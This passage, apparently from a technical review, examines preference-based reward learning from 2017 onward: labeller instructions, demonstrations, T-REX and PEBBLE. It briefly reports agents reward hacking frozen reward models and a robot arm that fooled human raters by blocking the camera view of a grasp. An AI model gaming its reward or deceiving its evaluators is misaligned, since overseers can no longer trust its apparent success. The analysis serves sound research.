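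In the robot tasks, the scripted teacher gave 350, 700 or 1,400 labels. With 700 labels, the agents nearly matched those trained on the true reward in all eight tasks, although their training was less stable. Human labels ranged from half as efficient as scripted ones to equally efficient, depending on the task. Most of the human labels came from contractors who didn't know the tasks or the algorithm, but one of the researchers labelled two tasks, Reacher and Cheetah, because time was short.

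These ratios are rough, since each human curve shows a single run. Freire and colleagues found that the results of an implementation of the method varied widely between random seeds, even on small tasks with a scripted teacher. They suspected that the clips were too similar. The agent avoids situations that the reward model scores low, so the labeller may never see a good situation that the model has wrongly scored low. When they made the agent act at random 10% of the time while it collected clips, the results became much more stable.

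With 1,400 scripted labels, the agents did slightly better than those trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues called this surprising and suggested that the learned reward was better shaped, because the fitting procedure assigns positive rewards to behaviour that usually comes before high reward. The counting rule above could produce this effect. A robot's push-off often falls in the same clip as the fast stride after it, so push-offs appear more often in preferred clips and their predicted reward rises, even if the true reward counts only speed. In the conference version, Christiano and colleagues added that the improvement may have come from small changes in the relative scale of the rewards or from the bonus they gave the agent for keeping its actions varied.

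One conference reviewer of the paper by Christiano and colleagues found the shaping explanation unsatisfying, and argued that labels derived from the true reward should do strictly worse than the reward itself. This doesn't quite follow, because although the labels contain less information, an agent may learn faster from a less accurate reward if it comes sooner after the action. Another reviewer suspected that people judge by "value, or something like it" and not strictly by reward, and that this might add a kind of shaping. This tendency can't explain the results with scripted labels, because the scripted teacher compares only summed rewards. It is a more plausible explanation for the cases where human labels did better.

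Ant, a four-legged robot, was the only robot for which human labels clearly beat scripted ones, even though the scripted labels followed the true reward exactly. This was apparently because the labellers were told to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright. The true reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but it was less useful.

### Results on Atari

The Atari games were harder than the robot tasks. In BeamRider and Pong, agents trained with 3,300 labels from the scripted teacher matched or came close to those trained on the true reward. In Seaquest and Qbert they eventually came near that level but learned more slowly. In SpaceInvaders and Breakout they improved a lot but never reached it. Christiano and colleagues say in one sentence that the scripted teacher again gave 350, 700 or 1,400 labels, but they discuss results with 3,300, so the smaller numbers are probably a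 slip carried over from the robot tasks.

In most Atari games, human labels worked about as well as the same number of scripted labels or slightly worse, and often only about as well as 40% fewer scripted labels. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the gap may come from labelling mistakes, disagreement between contractors who labelled the same run, or the uneven pace of labelling, which could concentrate the labels on a few kinds of situation.

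The clearest failure was Qbert, where the agent trained on human labels got stuck on the first level. Christiano and colleagues suspected the short, confusing clips, but agents trained on scripted labels did learn the game, so neither the clips nor the summed-reward model can have been the whole problem. The scripted labels were based on the exact number of points in each clip, which a person had to work out from 1.7 seconds of video. In the blog post *Learning through human feedback*, Leike, Martic and Legg (2017), the three DeepMind members of the team, name both Breakout and Qbert as games where the system "failed to work at all". The paper describes substantial progress in Breakout, but with scripted labels, while the blog post is about human feedback.

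In the driving game Enduro, by contrast, the agent trained on human labels beat the one trained on the true reward, and Leike and colleagues describe its results as superhuman. An agent that explores at random rarely overtakes a car, so it gets little reward to learn from, and scripted labels don't help because they come from the same reward. The human labellers tended to reward any progress towards overtaking. Their choices didn't follow the game's points, but the summed-reward model could fit them by assigning reward to that progress.

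Christiano and colleagues estimated that one Atari run cost about $25 in computing and about $36 in labelling, based on five hours of work at the US minimum wage. They concluded that reducing the number of labels further would soon bring diminishing returns.

### What happened when they removed parts of the system

Christiano and colleagues also removed or replaced parts of the system one at a time, using 700 scripted labels per robot task and 5,500 per Atari game. With one exception, the curves again average five runs for each robot task and three for each Atari game.

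The most striking failure occurred in Pong, when all the labels were collected at the start of training. The agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and it played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots indefinitely. Leike and colleagues explain that the agent later reaches situations that the reward model was not trained on, where the model may predict too much reward. The early clips also came from an agent that could hardly play, so they presumably showed many lost points and few won ones. The reward model therefore needs new labels as the agent improves, even if the formula linking labels to rewards is good.

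Choosing pairs by disagreement was less important, and in some tasks it did worse than choosing at random. Christiano and colleagues call it a crude approximation. They would have preferred to choose the pairs whose labels had the highest expected value to the learner, but left that for later work.

In another experiment, a program supplied the true total reward of each segment instead of a comparison, and the reward model learned to make its own sum match that total. A total contains more information than a comparison, including the level of the rewards, since adding a constant to every step would change every total. Yet comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks. Christiano and colleagues think this is because the size of the rewards varies a lot, which makes the exact totals hard to fit, whereas a comparison only requires the model to get the order right. Neither method was consistently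 better in Atari, where they had limited each reward to between −1 and 1, which mostly removes this difficulty. Both methods add up the steps in the same way, so the experiment supports comparing segments over scoring them but doesn't test the sum.

### Behaviours without a reward function

The remaining experiments had no true reward. The researchers taught Hopper, a one-legged robot, to do backflips and land upright, using 900 comparisons and less than an hour of labelling. Half-Cheetah learned to run on one leg from 800 comparisons. An Enduro agent learned to keep level with other cars instead of passing them from about 1,300 comparisons, though changes in the background disrupted this behavior.

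According to OpenAI's blog post *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the backflip took about 70 hours of simulated experience. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward function by hand, which produced a backflip they found much less elegant. This is good evidence that comparisons can convey a goal that is hard to write down. It is weaker evidence that ordinary labellers could do the same, because the researchers gave all the feedback for these behaviours themselves and judged the results by eye.

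The same post describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead learned to move its hand into the camera's line of sight. This looked like a successful grasp to the people comparing the clips. OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made it easier for the evaluators to judge depth.

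## What labellers were told to judge

The white lines changed what labellers could see in a clip. Christiano and colleagues also gave contractors written instructions that asked for something close to the judgement the summed-reward model assumes, so the labels may have fitted the model partly because of the instructions.

### The 2017 instructions

Contractors had to pick the clip in which better things happened. The instructions for the robot clips added, "Only decide on events you actually witness in the clip." The Atari instructions were nearly identical but also told contractors not to worry about how the agent got into its situation, so it didn't matter, for example, if one agent had more lives left or had reached a more advanced level.

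The effect of these sentences is easiest to see by comparing the sum with regret, the alternative score proposed by Knox and colleagues. If chance plays no part in what an action leads to, the regret of a segment with its sign reversed is

$$\sum_t r_t + V(s_{\text{end}}) - V(s_{\text{start}}),$$

where *V*(*s*) is the state value, the return expected from state *s* onward under the best policy. The first term is the partial return. A labeller who judges by the whole expression also gives credit for a promising position at the end of the clip and makes allowances for a bad one at the start.

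Labellers were told to judge only what happens in the clip, which excludes the value of the end state. A labeller who sees the lunging robot pitch forward should ignore the coming fall and count the ground it covers. Labellers were also told to ignore how the agent got into its situation, which excludes the value of the start state. An agent gets no allowance for starting the clip surrounded by enemies and no credit for starting it with three lives left.

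The contractors who compared robot clips were given only the instruction to judge events they saw in the clip. Someone who preferred a robot that got up off the ground to one that was already running but slowing down could fairly say they were doing that.

Contractors labelling Atari clips also had to play each game for five minutes first, because it's often unclear from a short clip what a game is about. Playing presumably made them better at guessing what would happen after a clip, and so made the instruction to ignore later events more necessary.

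One rule covered clips in which the agent is already dead. If the clip showed only the aftermath, contractors were to treat it as average play. If it showed the death, or might contain a frame of it, they were to treat it as definitely bad. This penalises the agent only for the moment of death. Without the rule, a labeller might mark the agent down again in every later clip, and the reward model would count the same death several times. The rule doesn't quite match the game's score, because a dead agent earns no points and a scripted teacher would therefore rank the aftermath below any clip in which the agent scored.

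Christiano and colleagues also removed the standard robot tasks' penalty on large torques from the true reward, because labellers could not see torques in a video.

### Do the rules describe a sum?

The instructions also included a short guide to good and bad behaviour in each task. Christiano and colleagues don't discuss whether these guides are consistent with a sum of rewards. The check below is this report's own analysis, based on the guides' wording.

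Some of the guides are clearly consistent with a sum. Swimmer and Cheetah should move to the right as fast as possible, and the distance covered in a clip is the sum of the distances covered in each step. In Pong, winning a point is good and losing one is bad. In BeamRider, shooting an enemy ship is good and getting shot is "very bad", but the labeller has to decide how many enemy ships make up for one hit.

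Hopper's guide is different. The first priority is for the robot's centre to move to the right, and if two robots are roughly tied on this, the one whose centre is higher wins. Suppose a labeller treats distances within 0.2 metres of each other as roughly tied, and compares these clips:

| Clip | Distance to the right | Average height |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 m | 1.4 m |
| B | 0.15 m | 1.2 m |
| C | 0.30 m | 1.0 m |

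Clip A beats clip B on height, B beats clip C on height, and C beats A on distance. No model that gives each clip a single score, including the one based on regret, can reproduce all three judgements, because A would have to score more than B, B more than C, and C more than A. A reward for distance with a small bonus for height can still get many pairs right, and the others count as labelling mistakes under the logistic curve.

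The guide for Ant ranks standing upright first. If both robots are upright or neither is, the one moving faster to the right wins. (A further clause favours a fallen robot with a higher centre, but it conflicts with this tiebreaker and is ignored here.) Suppose a labeller counts a clip as upright only if the robot stays upright throughout. Replacing one step of standing still with one step of sliding fast to the right on its back then makes the clip worse if the robot is upright in every other step, because the clip no longer counts as upright. If the robot has fallen elsewhere in the clip, the clip already doesn't count as upright, so the same change makes it better by adding speed. Under summed reward, swapping one step for another changes the total by the same amount whatever the other steps are, so no summed reward can match both judgements.

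The rule does become a sum if the labeller counts upright steps instead, and each upright step earns more than speed could earn over the whole clip. Multiplying posture by speed doesn't solve the problem. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) describes a walking reward of this kind, under which a fallen walker earns nothing in that step, however fast it slides. Speed in other steps can still make up for the fall. An upright walker earns 0.5 per step for standing still and 1 for moving at the target speed, so three steps of standing still earn 1.5, while two steps of walking and one upside down earn 2.

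Reacher, a robot arm, should keep its tip as close as possible to a target. The guide adds that being near for a while and far for a while is worse than staying at an intermediate distance for the whole clip. Write *r*(*d*) for the reward at distance *d*, and suppose the arm spends half of one clip at distance *n* and half at distance *f*, and all of the other clip at the midpoint. The sum agrees with the guide only if

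$$r\left(\frac{n+f}{2}\right) > \frac{r(n)+r(f)}{2}.$$

This holds for all distances only if the reward falls faster than linearly as distance grows. For example, suppose the mixed clip is split equally between distances of 2 and 10 centimetres, and the steady clip stays at the midpoint of 6. If the reward is minus the distance, both clips average −6 and the sum predicts a tie. If it is minus the square of the distance, the mixed clip averages −52 and the steady one −36, so the steady clip has the higher sum, consistent with the guide.

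The Reacher guide is therefore compatible with the summed-reward model, but it restricts the shape of the reward. It also rules out judging by the end of the clip, since a steady arm beats both an arm that moves from far to near and one that moves from near to far. The guide for the double pendulum has a similar rule about height.

These conflicts did little visible harm. Ant was the robot task where human labels did best, even though the criterion in its guide isn't, in general, a sum of rewards. The Reacher guide may not have mattered much, because one of the researchers labelled that task.

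### Later instructions

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) again used contractors with no experience of reinforcement learning and told them to judge only the outcome visible in the segments. The instruction didn't fully determine how they labelled. In Pong and Breakout, for example, the labeller valued hitting the ball above scoring points.

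Other researchers kept the priority rules. *S-EPOA* (2024) uses almost the same rule for a running walker as the 2017 guide uses for Ant, but omits the clause about height. The argument about swapping steps therefore applies to it directly.

The value of the end state counted again under the instructions in *Preference Transformer* (2023). The researchers did the labelling themselves, choosing which of two three-second clips was more helpful in achieving the agent's objective. If a walker was about to fall, they marked the clip down even if the walker had travelled further. The lunging robot, which should beat the steady one under the 2017 wording, should probably lose to it under the 2023 wording.

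The same paper compares human labels with scripted ones, on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 an expert. With a standard reward model, switching from scripted to human labels lowered the average score on walking and hopping tasks from 79.6 to 62.4. With a model that weights the steps and lets rewards depend on earlier steps, the same switch raised the score from 80.1 to 83.7. This is what one would expect if the human labels didn't fit a plain sum. But most of the drop came from a single Hopper dataset where results varied enormously between runs, and ordinary labelling mistakes could also have contributed.

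Instructions can also change the goal. In *LEMUR* (2026), the researchers labelled 50-step clips of a simulated cheetah under two short written instructions. One labeller was to prefer fast running, and the other calm, low-effort movement. Agents trained on 200 comparisons from the first labeller learned long, bounding strides, while those trained on 200 from the second learned a low, crouched gait. A study of whether instructions change how people judge clips therefore has to keep the goal fixed.

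### An experiment on influencing labellers

Knox and colleagues suspected in 2022 that people can judge either by the quality of decisions or by outcomes, and that training or the labelling interface can influence which they do. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues later influenced how people judge in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), where RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.

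Participants first learned a delivery game on a grid. They lost one point for each move, or two on brick, gained one for each coin and lost one for each roadblock. Reaching the destination earned 50 points and hitting a sheep lost 50, and either ended the game. Participants then compared pairs of short paths, mostly three moves long. Because everyone had learned the same point values, the researchers could calculate each path's partial return and regret and see which better predicted the choices.

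They tried to push people towards each model in several ways:

- **Showing the number.** The screen displayed each path's partial return or regret, but nobody told participants to use it.
- **Training.** Participants learned to calculate one of the two quantities and practised using it, with feedback. Those trained on the sum also learned not to choose a path because the van looked likely to score more later, which is close to the 2017 instruction.
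- **Training, then a new game.** After the same training, participants compared paths from a space game with different points.
- **Changing the question.** The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" Other groups answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", to encourage use of the sum, or "Which path reflects better decision-making?", to encourage use of regret.

The table gives the percentage of choices that each model predicted correctly, first in the control group and then in the group pushed towards that model.

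| Intervention | Participants (sum / regret / control) | Predicted by the sum | Predicted by regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the number | 39 / 43 / 42 | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Training | 10 / 10 / 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Training, then a new game | 10 / 10 / 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| Changing the question | 9 / 9 / 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

All four shifts towards the sum were statistically significant, but only showing the number and training in the same game shifted choices significantly towards regret. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues think calculating regret in an unfamiliar game was too tiring, and participants in that group reported more difficulty focusing. There was also less room for improvement, because the control groups already chose more in line with regret. In a further experiment, where tunnels moved the van to random places,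 new questions did not significantly shift choices towards the models they were meant to encourage.

The pushed labels usually produced better reward functions when the researchers fitted the matching model to them, but training towards the sum was an exception. Few of the pairs in that experiment included a path that ended early, so the comparisons did little to determine the level of the rewards. Adding 50 artificial comparisons that included such a path improved the results, which suggests that this was at least part of the problem.

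The study has several limits. Apart from the group that saw the numbers, each condition had only nine or ten people, who made about 50 choices each. The significance tests treat these choices as independent, but choices by the same person are probably related, so the evidence is weaker than the *p*-values suggest. The researchers also excluded 33 of 60 participants in the question experiment and 19 of 49 in the training experiment for misunderstanding the game or not paying attention. In the latter, they excluded 9 of the 19 people trained on the sum but only 1 of the 11 trained on regret, so the remaining groups may have differed in more than their training. The trained groups also answered a question that named the quantity they had learned, so the measured effect of training includes any effect of the question. Finally, adding up points on a grid is much easier than judging a video of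 a robot whose reward nobody has written down.

### What this means for uninstructed judgement

The control groups are the closest this study has to uninstructed labellers, and regret predicted their choices better than the sum did in all four experiments. People who had learned to use the sum could follow it without always agreeing that it picked the better path. In the original game, they rated how often they agreed with the rule at 4.2 on average, on a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed). Those taught regret gave an average of 6.3.

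The success of the 2017 system is therefore weak evidence that people naturally judge clips by summed reward. Christiano and colleagues asked labellers to judge that way, and had no comparison group without the instructions. It's also unclear how closely the contractors followed the instructions. Changing one question raised summed reward's accuracy by about 10 percentage points, and training raised it by about 22. The 2017 instructions were more explicit than the question but came without the practice and feedback, so their effect may have been between the two.

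This isn't necessarily a problem for someone building such a system. If labellers can learn to give the kind of answer the model assumes, writing a page of instructions is easier than developing a new model. But a researcher who uses the summed-reward model without such instructions, and simply asks people which clip they prefer, can't rely on the 2017 results to show that the answers will fit the model.

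## Adding demonstrations to comparisons

In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues, three of whom had worked on the 2017 system, kept its formula and its instruction to judge only what a clip shows. They added recordings of an expert playing each game to solve two problems with learning from comparisons alone.

One problem was coverage. An agent that begins by acting at random sees only a small part of a difficult game. Its clips look much alike, so a labeller can't convey much by choosing between them. The other problem was the rate of information. A choice between two clips carries at most one bit, and Ibarz and colleagues assumed 750 labels an hour, so a labeller supplies a few hundred bits an hour. A demonstration records about 15 decisions a second and takes the agent to places it would not find alone. (PEBBLE, a later method, used unsupervised exploration instead of demonstrations to get varied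 early clips.)

### Pretraining from demonstrations

The agent learned with deep Q-learning from demonstrations (DQfD), an algorithm from Todd Hester and colleagues. DQfD estimates an action value, which is the return expected after taking a given action in a given situation. For the expert's recorded steps, an extra loss pushes the value of the expert's action at least 1 above the value of every other action, so the agent starts out imitating the expert.

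The imitating agent then plays, and the labeller compares 500 pairs of its clips. The system trains the reward model on these labels and then pretrains the agent a second time, because DQfD also needs rewards for the demonstrated steps and the untrained reward model could supply only small random ones. The main loop then runs for 500 rounds of 100,000 steps each. After each round, the labeller provides new labels and the system trains the reward model further.

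Ibarz and colleagues changed several parts of the 2017 system. They replaced the actor-critic algorithm with DQfD and used a single reward model instead of several. They chose clips uniformly at random, because choosing by disagreement between reward models had not improved results and had slowed training. The reward model scored only observations, since adding the agent's action as an input didn't help.

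They did not change how the model linked rewards to labels. Clips still lasted 25 steps, a clip's score was still the sum of its predicted rewards, and the loss was still cross-entropy with an assumed 10% chance of a random answer. To justify the formula, they cited the Bradley–Terry model and Elo's chess ratings, which support the logistic curve but give no reason to score a clip by summing its rewards.

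### Automatic labels

In some experiments, the system also generated labels from the demonstrations without asking anyone. It paired each clip in the first batch with a random demonstration clip and recorded the demonstration clip as better. The first batch had 500 pairs, or 1,000 clips, so this added 1,000 labels.

An automatic label records who produced a clip, but the reward model fits it as if the expert's clip had the higher summed reward. As with any label, the fit depends on how often each kind of step occurs in the two clips, so the reward rises for anything more common in expert play, whether or not it earns points. Ibarz and colleagues note that this is closely related to generative adversarial imitation learning, in which a network learns to tell expert behaviour from the agent's and the agent is trained to make the two harder to tell apart.

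The automatic label is right on average, because an expert usually earns more per step, but it can be wrong for a particular pair. The expert may lose a life in one clip while the agent scores in the other. More often, where points are rare, neither clip contains any. Suppose 5% of the expert's clips include points and none of the agent's do. By summed reward, 95% of the pairs are then ties, but the automatic labels mark the expert's clip as better in all of them. The reward model can fit the labels on these ties only by rewarding the places the expert passes through.

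In a game that is hard to explore, this mistake can help, since it leaves a trail for the agent to follow. Automatic labels improved results in Private Eye, Hero and Montezuma's Revenge, the three games that Ibarz and colleagues had added because they are hard to explore. The labels made little difference in most other games and hurt results in Breakout, where the expert never used the best strategy, which is to tunnel through the wall of bricks and let the ball bounce behind it.

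Regret would probably be a better score for such labels than summed reward. A good player's decisions are close to the best available even during an uneventful stretch, so the expert's clip should usually have the lower regret. But using regret also depends on the expert being good, and it would not have solved the problem in Breakout.

### Results on nine games

Six of the nine games came from the 2017 experiments. The full schedule had 6,800 labels, and shorter ones had 3,400, 1,700 and about 1,130. A scripted teacher provided most labels, with three runs per condition. Human labellers worked on the full and half schedules, without automatic labels. Each agent trained for 50 million steps.

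Ibarz and colleagues give different counts of the games in which their method beat pure imitation. They give seven in the abstract. In the results, they report an advantage in every game except Private Eye, which makes eight, and say that in six games it held in every condition. In the discussion, they again give seven, but specify about 1,000 comparisons. The counts are compatible if eight is the best case, seven is the result with few comparisons, and six is the number that held in every condition, but Ibarz and colleagues don't explain them this way.

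The table compares the expert's average score with the scores of two DQfD agents. One learned from 6,800 scripted labels plus automatic ones, and the other from the game's true reward.

| Game | Expert | Learned reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 16,204 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 38 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 71,023 | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 3,000 | 4,640 |
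| Pong | −8 | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Qbert | 89,210 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 500 | 12,400 |

Ibarz and colleagues claim superhuman results in two games, Pong and Enduro, although by these figures the agent also beat the expert in Breakout. The agent that learned from labels usually did worse than the one with the true reward, but its labels covered less than 1% of its experience.

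In Private Eye and Montezuma's Revenge, agents with comparisons but no demonstrations made no progress. Demonstrations were enough to get the agent started in Montezuma's Revenge. In Private Eye, adding comparisons to demonstrations seriously damaged performance unless the system also used automatic labels. Points are rare in both games, so most pairs of clips are ties and the labels carry little information.

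Comparisons also don't show how much better one clip is than another. A clip worth 10 points gets the same label against one worth 11 as against one worth 100, so the reward model can learn the difference only from other pairs that include clips with scores in between. In Seaquest, the agent steers a submarine that must surface for air, but it never learned to surface, partly because the labels didn't convey how much more it is worth to bring divers to the surface. Hiding the end of each game from the agent also contributed, because the small penalty for dying didn't outweigh the extra time it gained for shooting enemies.

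### Where the learned reward went wrong

Human labels gave better results than scripted ones only in Beamrider, and clearly worse results in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. Labelling mistakes, at 5% to 10%, explain part of the gap in Montezuma's Revenge. The labeller there also penalised deaths, which the game's score doesn't, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout, the labeller cared most about hitting the ball. The agent could sometimes gain by missing the ball and making an easy hit on the restart, because summed reward counts every hit, including those made possible by a miss.

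Ibarz and colleagues also found that labellers preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. These preferences produced "reward pits", where the agent repeated the same fruitless behaviour instead of exploring.

The summed-reward model may have contributed to these pits. Suppose the labeller judges a clip by how much closer the agent gets to a ladder. If the agent walks to the ladder and back, the gain and the loss cancel. But the reward model can fit many of the same labels by giving 0.1 to every step near the ladder. An agent that paces beside the ladder for 1,000 steps then collects 100, and it can keep collecting reward indefinitely without getting any closer.

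Ibarz and colleagues also tested what happens without new labels. They froze reward models from successful runs and used them to train new agents from scratch. The new agents did not do significantly better than the original ones in any game, although a finished reward model should have made the task easier. They did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The predicted reward kept rising while the true score collapsed, a failure known as reward hacking.

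Ibarz and colleagues attribute the loopholes to imprecise timing. Predicted and true rewards matched better over 1,000 steps than over 25, and an agent can exploit a reward that comes at slightly the wrong moment. For example, if part of the reward for picking up a key arrives during the approach, the agent can collect it repeatedly by approaching and backing away. The labels apply to whole clips, so they are consistent with this error as long as the approach and the pickup always occur together. If labelling continues, the labeller soon sees clips of an agent approaching without picking up the key and rates them lower. Persistent reward hacking occurred only when the reward model was frozen.

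Imprecise timing was harmless in some games. In Qbert, the human labels did not capture whether the agent had covered one tile or two in a clip, but over 1,000 steps the learned reward followed the score well. In Enduro, the reward model's loss was more than four times its lowest possible value, because the scripted teacher distinguished clips that differed by a single point. The model missed most of these distinctions but learned that crashes are bad, which was enough for the agent to play well.

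### Robotics: features of whole trajectories

Roboticists were using a similar formula without cutting trajectories into clips. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, asked people to compare two trajectories of a simulated car driving among others. In this line of work a designer picks the features that matter, such as speed or distance from the centre of the lane, and the algorithm learns only their weights. Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, write the score of trajectory ξ as

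$$R(\xi) = w \cdot \Phi(\xi),$$

where Φ(ξ) is the list of feature values and *w* the list of weights. The logistic curve then turns the difference between two scores into a probability, as in the 2017 Atari work.

This score is a sum of step rewards if each feature is itself a sum over steps. If Φ(ξ) = Σₜ φ(*s*ₜ), where φ(*s*ₜ) lists the feature values in the state at step *t*, then

$$R(\xi) = w \cdot \sum_t \phi(s_t) = \sum_t w \cdot \phi(s_t),$$

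and the reward for a step is *w* · φ(*s*ₜ). Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, define the score this way. So do Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, but they add in a footnote that the features can be any function of the whole trajectory. Several of their own tasks use this freedom:

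| Feature | Task | Is it a sum of step rewards? |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance to the goal | Robot arm | Yes, if all trajectories are equally long |
| Final distance to the landing pad | Lunar lander | Only if the reward can depend on which step is the last |
| Minimum distance to other cars | Driving | Only if the state records the closest approach so far |
| Maximum height of the object | Tossing | Only if the state records the greatest height so far |

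Like Ant's rule about standing upright, a minimum can't be written as a sum over steps, because the effect of changing one step depends on the others. In a two-step drive where the nearest car is either 10 or 2 metres away at each step, changing one step from 10 to 2 lowers the minimum by 8 if the other step is at 10, but by nothing if the other is at 2. A driver who cares only about the smallest distance to another car therefore doesn't judge by summed reward, unless the state includes a memory of earlier steps.

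The roboticists could allow this flexibility because they compared whole trajectories. The two trajectories in each of Bıyık and Sadigh's pairs also had the same starting state and the same movements by the other cars, so neither began with an advantage. However, someone had to choose the features by hand. In the doctoral thesis *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (2017), Sadigh acknowledged that a person's true reward might not be a weighted sum of the chosen features, and used 100 comparisons to estimate how far the learned reward was from the true one. This was an unusually early check on the form of the reward, although it couldn't show which part of the form was wrong. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024) still uses a weighted sum of features.

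Palan and colleagues and Bıyık and colleagues also combined demonstrations with comparisons, but they treated a demonstration as weak evidence about the weights. Before any comparisons, the probability of a set of weights is proportional to

$$\exp\Big(\beta \sum_D w \cdot \Phi(\xi_D)\Big),$$

where the sum runs over the demonstrations. Weights that give the demonstrations high scores start out more probable, and each comparison then updates these probabilities. Bıyık and colleagues normally set β to 0.02, while the matching coefficient for comparisons was 1. A clumsy demonstration therefore has limited influence, whereas an automatic label in the Atari system counted as much as a labeller's answer.

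With simulated users, Palan and colleagues found that one demonstration and 10 comparisons estimated the weights as well as 20 to 35 comparisons alone, depending on the task. On the robot arm task, where the arm is hard to control by hand, three demonstrations worked less well than one. In a study with 15 people and a real arm, most preferred the robot trained with one demonstration and 15 comparisons to one trained with five demonstrations, but the participants did not find it easier to train. Several complained of waiting about 45 seconds for each question.

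### T-REX: from ranked demonstrations to snippets

Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, compared the demonstrations themselves. Their method, T-REX, takes mediocre demonstrations ranked from worst to best and learns a reward that explains the ranking. They hoped that an agent maximizing this reward would outdo the best demonstration. The reward model uses the same summed score and cross-entropy loss as in 2017.

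Twelve demonstrations give only 66 pairs, too few to train a network, so Brown and colleagues cut random snippets from each pair of demonstrations. The snippets were 50 steps long for simulated robots and 50 to 100 for most Atari games. They always labeled the snippet from the higher-ranked demonstration as the better one, which produced 5,000 or 6,000 training pairs per task. The method assumes that a demonstration's rank also applies to its snippets, and they acknowledge that the labels are noisy.

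The lunging robot and the steady one show how the assumption can fail. The steady robot covers 5 metres over the whole episode and the lunging one covers 3, so every snippet of the steady robot is labelled better than any snippet of the lunging one. But if the lunging robot moves evenly within each stage, three of the eight three-step snippets in its episode cover more ground than the steady robot's 1.5 metres, so the label contradicts the summed distance in those three cases.

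Errors like these average out over many pairs if they affect all kinds of step equally. Here they all affect snippets that include the lunge, so the model learns from this pair that lunging is bad, even though the lunge covers the most ground. A labeller who knew the robot was about to fall might give the same answers. T-REX labels therefore resemble judgements based more on the eventual outcome than on what happens in the snippet.

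In Atari, Brown and colleagues required the snippet from the better game to start no earlier than the one from the worse game, which worked better than choosing snippets freely. They suggest that this rule encourages rewards that rise as the game progresses. Such a reward is closer to a measure of progress than to a count of points. The learned reward for Breakout fits this description. Among the frames they examined, the highest-scoring one showed a wall with many bricks gone and the lowest-scoring one showed an intact wall, whereas the game itself gives points only when a brick breaks.

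In Enduro, agents trained on the snippets scored no points, so Brown and colleagues used whole games instead, keeping only every third to sixth frame.

When demonstrations were ranked by their true scores, T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of eight Atari games and scored nothing in the eighth, Hero. When online workers compared videos of whole games instead, their majority choices agreed with the true scores in 59% to 88% of pairs, depending on the game, and T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five games. A summed-reward model can evidently produce good agents from labels that often conflict with the summed true reward, so an agent's success is poor evidence of how its labellers judged.

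Brown and colleagues contrast their 66 comparisons with the 3,400 labels they say Ibarz and colleagues used, but the scores they quote for Ibarz and colleagues come from the full schedule of 6,800 labels. T-REX did better in Breakout, Qbert and Seaquest, despite much worse demonstrations, and worse in the other four games that both groups tried. Comparing label counts also overstates the saving in human time, because each of the 66 comparisons requires someone to watch two whole games, which Christiano and colleagues had used short clips to avoid.

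## PEBBLE and SURF: methods built on the summed reward

Later work returned to short clips and tried to learn more from each comparison. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) used no demonstrations and trained the agent repeatedly on its old experience. *SURF*, published a year later, made extra training pairs from each label. Both methods use the 2017 formula unchanged and include a step that relies on a clip's score being a sum.

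### How PEBBLE works

The agents of 2017 learned with on-policy algorithms such as TRPO and A2C, which use each batch of steps for an update and then discard it. This suits a reward model that keeps changing, because the agent never reuses steps with outdated rewards. But it takes a lot of experience, and Lee and colleagues argue that it also requires more labels. They used soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy algorithm that stores every step in a replay buffer and learns from it many times.

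PEBBLE begins with 10,000 steps of exploration, before anyone gives a label. During this phase the agent's reward in state *s*ₜ is

$$r^{\text{int}}(s_t) = \log \lVert s_t - s_t^{(k)} \rVert,$$

where *s*ₜ⁽ᵏ⁾ is the *k*-th nearest state to *s*ₜ among all those in the buffer. A state far from everything the agent has visited earns a high reward, so the agent spreads out. Averaged over many states, this quantity estimates their entropy, which is high when the agent covers the possible states evenly. The purpose is to give the labeller varied clips from the start, as Ibarz and colleagues had done with demonstrations.

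Labelling then starts. In the walking and running tasks, the system stops every 20,000 steps to collect labels on pairs of 50-step segments. It chooses pairs whose predicted preference is close to one half. When the budget was 1,400 labels, two of the tasks had ten sessions of 140 labels each.

The reward model consists of three networks whose outputs lie between −1 and 1. Lee and colleagues fit them with the cross-entropy loss and the plain summed-reward formula. They present the formula as following the Bradley–Terry model and say it assumes that the probability of preferring a segment depends exponentially on its summed reward, but they don't argue for this assumption.

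After each session, the system replaces every reward stored in the buffer with the new prediction. This includes steps from the exploration phase, where task rewards replace the rewards for novelty. SAC then learns from the updated buffer until the next session.

### Why relabelling needs a reward for every step

Each entry in the buffer is a transition: a state *s*, an action *a*, the next state *s*′ and a reward *r*. SAC trains a network *Q*(*s*, *a*) to estimate action values. It draws transitions at random and reduces the squared error

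$$\big(Q(s,a) - r - \gamma \bar V(s')\big)^2,$$

where *V̄*(*s*′) is the current estimate of the return from the next state, including SAC's bonus for varied actions. The transitions in one batch come from many different episodes, and each needs a reward of its own.

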